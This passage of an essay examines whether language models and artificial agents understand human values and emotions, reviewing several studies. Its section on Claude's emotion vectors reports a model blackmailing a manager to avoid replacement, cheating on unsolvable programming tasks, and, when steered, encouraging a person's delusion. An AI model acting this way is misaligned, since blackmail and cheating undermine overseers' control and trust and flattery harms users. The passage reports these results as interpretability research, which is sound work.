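| Listing associations, first experiment | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing associations, second experiment | 0.33 | 0.91 |

The models of 2026 still rate words much as people do, though we can't tell from an average over 14 features whether they are still better on emotion than on the senses. Their associations are far less like people's. A person asked about "art" might mention awe or a favourite concert. Compared with people, the models listed more words that merely go with the target word, and fewer emotions and other inner states. Larger models gave more human-like ratings but not more human-like associations, and the models' lists resembled one another more than they resembled people's.

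Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover the emotional side of a word when asked about it but, when answering freely, don't draw on it as people do. Similarly, some blind people know the colours of fruit but don't use them for sorting. This need not be a failure of understanding, since a judge who hears "justice" and thinks of "court" before anger still understands the word. Developers also train models to answer in a certain style, which may affect what they list.

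### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Ratings and lists show only what a model produces. Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the internal activity of one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average for all the emotions and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This gave them a "vector" for each emotion, a list of numbers describing a direction in which the model's activity can shift.

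The vectors for fear and anxiety were similar, and those for joy and sadness pointed in roughly opposite directions. The vectors varied most along a dimension that correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The researchers didn't find this surprising, since even a simple analysis of emotion words might show the same structure.

A more revealing test used a message from a man who says he feels great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and wants more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" vector rose, although the man sounded just as cheerful. The model was apparently responding to the danger rather than to frightened language.

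To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them, a method they call steering. They first had the model choose between pairs of activities, such as being trusted with something important and formatting data into tables, and turned its choices into ratings like those used in chess. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303.

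In another test, the model played an AI assistant at a fictional company. It read emails revealing that the company would soon replace it and that the manager in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the manager in 22% of trials. Slightly strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and slightly strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the final one too often identified the scenario as a test.

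They also gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. It cheated in about 5% of trials when they greatly weakened the "desperate" vector, and in about 70% when they greatly strengthened it. In at least one case it cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. So the vectors do more than help the model choose emotional words.

Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts make it behave as a person with those emotions might. They stress that this doesn't imply the model feels anything. The same representations are active when it processes a user's emotions or a fictional character's, and they mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one character and found no convincing sign of one, though the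 model can refer back to earlier parts of a conversation.

The vectors count as affective patterns, which needn't be felt. An actor playing a desperate man may also represent desperation in detail and let it guide everything his character does. We couldn't tell from his performance whether he was desperate himself. The comparison is imperfect because we know the actor has feelings when he isn't acting, but we don't know whether Claude has any.

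### Whether users think AI understands values

People who talk to a chatbot for long enough may decide that it understands them. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which participants chatted for a month with "Day", a chatbot designed to seem human. The researchers then showed them charts of the values an AI had inferred from their conversations. Afterwards, 13 of 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values.

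This is weak evidence that they were right. The group was small, and the participants gave their opinions after seeing detailed portraits of themselves along with the AI's reasons. Some found the reasons persuasive enough to change their view of their own values on the spot. Five preferred the AI's portrait to the one based on their own answers. The AI may have corrected their mistakes, but people can also feel understood when they aren't, as some do after seeing a fortune-teller.

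More usefully, the study found that the AI's estimates correlated moderately with the participants' own ratings, at about 0.58. The AI also answered questions about values in each participant's voice, and the participants rated the answers without knowing how it had produced them. On personalised questions, answers based on their conversations matched their views 77% of the time, compared with 25% for answers based on inverted values.

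The AI could therefore predict a good deal about what the participants valued. But a person can know that her neighbour values loyalty without seeing what is good about it. The participants also distinguished understanding values from having them.

### Working out values from other values

People's values may be easier to predict than they seem, because people value many things as means to other things they value. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) remarks that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He can infer this from the cousin's probable wish to stay healthy. He argues that an AI could use the same reasoning to work out people's values, including their attitudes to disasters that have never happened.

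On his proposal, the value of an outcome *o* to a person is

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + the sum of *o*'s impacts on other outcomes she cares about.

Here r(*o*) is what *o* is worth to her in itself. The impact of *o* on another outcome is that outcome's expected value if *o* happens, minus its expected value if *o* doesn't.

Suppose Miriam assigns a value of −100 to having flu and 0 to avoiding it. She thinks her risk of flu is 5% with the vaccination and 20% without it. The expected values are −5 and −20, so the vaccination has an impact of 15. If she assigns the injection itself a value of −2 because it hurts, the vaccination's total value to her is 13. An AI that knew these facts could predict that she would choose the vaccination, even if it had never seen her make a similar choice.

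The most serious objection is that the reasoning needs a starting point. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. The man can't give a reason for hating pain. In the formula, his hatred of pain belongs in r(*o*), which the calculation takes as given. Friendship is similar, since in Aristotle's best kind of friendship, each friend wishes the other well for the other's own sake. An AI could use a network of causes and effects to work out what else people with these values would value, without seeing why anyone should have them.

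An AI can learn these starting points from what people say and do, which may be all it needs for prediction. Experientialists will reply that the AI knows that people hate pain only as a brute fact. But Hume's man can't explain why he hates pain either. If his experience gives him a better understanding, it must do so without giving him a reason he can state. Atiq's proposal that the pain itself is evidence of its badness would explain how this is possible.

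An observer can also misread people whose concepts differ from the observer's own. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery but buys her coffee at a fast-food restaurant. The only way to reach the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she doesn't realise that she can cut through it. An observer who assumes she knows this will wrongly conclude that she prefers fast food.

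In simulations of this situation, a program that assumed the person knew about the shortcuts got their preference backwards. A program that considered both what the person wanted and how they saw their surroundings got it right, and 100 human participants reasoned in a similar way. These results suggest that someone who has never had a friend might misread friendship, for example by taking a friend's honest criticism for hostility, but could correct the mistake by working out how friends see what they are doing.

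### Whether valence requires a life to lose

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, accepts that language models absorb human values from text and can convincingly imitate an empathic person. But he argues that they have no valence, meaning they don't experience anything as good or bad. An organism constantly has to repair itself and find food, or it dies. Events can therefore go well or badly for it, and in his view feelings such as pain and pleasure register this. A language model does nothing to keep itself running, and it stops if the power fails. He says models have "acquired preferences" and lack "inherent values".

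Heylighen's argument relies on the claim that only a self-maintaining system can feel, which critics can reasonably reject. Eyes evolved because they helped animals survive, but a camera can detect light without trying to survive. Similarly, feelings may have evolved to keep organisms alive, yet be possible in a system that doesn't maintain itself. He could answer that a feeling, unlike detecting light, has to matter to someone. This seems plausible for hunger and pain. It is less obvious for grief over a stranger's death, which may not affect whether the grieving person survives.

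Heylighen also claims that when a model writes that something makes it anxious, nothing has changed in its internal functioning. The study of Claude suggests that this is too strong, because the model's emotion vectors become more or less active during a conversation and affect what it does. Heylighen is more convincing when he says that the conversation doesn't change the model's weights or affect its answers to other users.

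A system that lacks feelings might still want things. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses "language agents", which combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. On many theories, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about, given what one believes. By that standard, the agent wanted a party. On a rival theory, wanting something requires a disposition to take pleasure in it, so an agent that couldn't feel pleasure wouldn't want anything.

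The same disagreement arose over whether Data, the android, could value a cat without feeling anxiety. If he could, a system like the party planner might value things whether or not it has experiences. But if valuing requires emotional vulnerability, the planner's behaviour can't show whether it values anything.

### An agent with three needs

*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build what Heylighen finds missing. The agent lives in a simple simulated world and must satisfy three competing needs to "survive". The paper contrasts it with a language model, which faces no such consequences for a wrong answer.

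Some researchers think feeling evolved to guide animals in situations where their instincts fail. An animal trapped in a burning building, for example, can't rely on normal breathing. If it feels itself suffocating, it can tell whether it is doing better or worse, and try something else before it dies. It must also track its needs separately. If it combined overheating and suffocation into a single score, it might escape the flames and still run out of air.

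The agent treats its three needs as separate and prioritizes whichever seems most important in the circumstances. It has no direct access to its simulated body, so it has to infer the body's condition from limited signals, and it can be wrong. Solms and colleagues suggest that the agent's changing confidence about whether it is meeting its needs could be a feeling.

The researchers discuss a possible test based on animal research. Zebrafish return to places where they have received drugs such as cocaine, which meet no nutritional need, and many scientists take this as a sign that the fish like how the drugs feel. The researchers predict that their agent would likewise keep returning to a place where it received signals that used to accompany a satisfied need.

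A sceptic will say that such behaviour would show only that the agent's reward system can be fooled. Solms and colleagues answer that addictive drugs fool people's reward systems in much the same way, and people certainly have feelings. They also concede that an unfeeling agent with a faulty sensor could pass the test, so they base their case on how the agent works rather than on where it goes.

They therefore imagine a version of Mary who studies affect instead of colour. She would know, they write, that a system like theirs "must infer its valenced states subjectively, qualitatively, and selectively". They conclude that there must be something it is like to be that system.

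The argument seems to use "subjective" in two senses. The agent's view of itself is subjective because it is limited to the agent's own signals and concerns its own needs. A warehouse robot's view of itself could be subjective in the same way. The robot might estimate its battery charge and motor temperature from imperfect sensors, treat them as separate problems, and deal with the more urgent one first. It doesn't obviously follow that the robot feels anything. Solms and his co-authors need a further reason to think that a state with this role must be felt, and many philosophers doubt that any description of a mechanism could provide one.

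Even if affective Mary could deduce that the agent feels, she might not know what its feelings are like, just as Jackson's Mary didn't know what seeing red was like. But she may be somewhat better placed than Jackson's Mary. Solms and colleagues point out that swapping someone's pleasure for pain would change what they did, whereas people whose reds and greens were swapped might behave normally. So affective Mary could perhaps work out from a description of suffocation that it feels bad, though it is harder to see how she could work out the particular way it feels bad.

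Feelings alone also wouldn't be enough to understand values. The agent doesn't use language and has no friends, so it has no obvious way to form the concept CRUEL or FRIENDSHIP. Even if it suffers when its needs go unmet, it may understand less about cruelty than a language model that feels nothing.

### The five abilities in language models

Language models do best at applying concepts and drawing inferences. In the Tylenol test, Claude's "terrified" vector responded to a dangerous dose even though the message didn't sound frightened. The value charts show that an AI can infer some of what people care about from ordinary conversation, with moderate accuracy. But both tests used written descriptions, so the models, like Ruth reading a short story, received details that someone had already noticed and put into words. The models' successes on these tests would still count even if no model had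 ever had an experience.

It is less clear whether models understand why a response is fitting. The Tylenol test resembles the revision test for copied feelings, because it changes the fact that makes alarm appropriate and checks whether the response changes too. But people have written a lot about overdoses, so the model may have learned to associate large doses with alarm without connecting the alarm to the harm. Researchers could test for this connection by inventing a substance and varying what makes it dangerous.

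They could also ask the model to explain its judgement, but its explanation might only repeat what people have written. Heylighen cites research suggesting that models make up plausible accounts of their own reasoning, as people sometimes do. For rationalists, a model that could defend its explanations in unfamiliar cases would understand why a response is fitting, whether or not it felt anything. Blaiklock thinks understanding a value also requires knowing what valuing something is like, so for him, whether a model could understand a value depends on whether it has experiences.

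Knowing what grief is like depends most directly on whether a model has experiences. A model that has never had one presumably doesn't know. Alter's cases of unearned knowledge leave open a small possibility that it could, but nobody has shown that predicting a widow's sentences puts a model into the state that grief leaves behind in her. If models do have experiences, those experiences may be nothing like ours. A model could feel something while processing a story about a funeral and still not know what it is like to lose a sister.

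Steering Claude's representations of emotion changes what it chooses, so they affect its behaviour whether or not it feels them. They don't always move it towards what is good. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it a message from someone who believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Normally, the model politely disagreed and suggested a way to test the belief. When the researchers strengthened the "loving" vector, it encouraged the belief and called it a gift. The response was warmer but probably worse for the person. A stronger representation of love therefore needn't make a system respond better to what someone needs. This doesn't show that the model lacks feelings, since affectionate people make the same mistake.

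The evidence that models can provide about experientialism also depends on whether they have experiences. Suppose a future model could explain and defend judgements about the shameful as well as any person. If it had no experiences, it would be close to Deonna and Teroni's emotionless creature, and it would be strong evidence against even weak general experientialism. If it had feelings, general experientialists could say that those feelings allowed it to understand. In either case, it would have learned the concept from people who had felt shame, so its success wouldn't show that beings without feelings could have created the concept.
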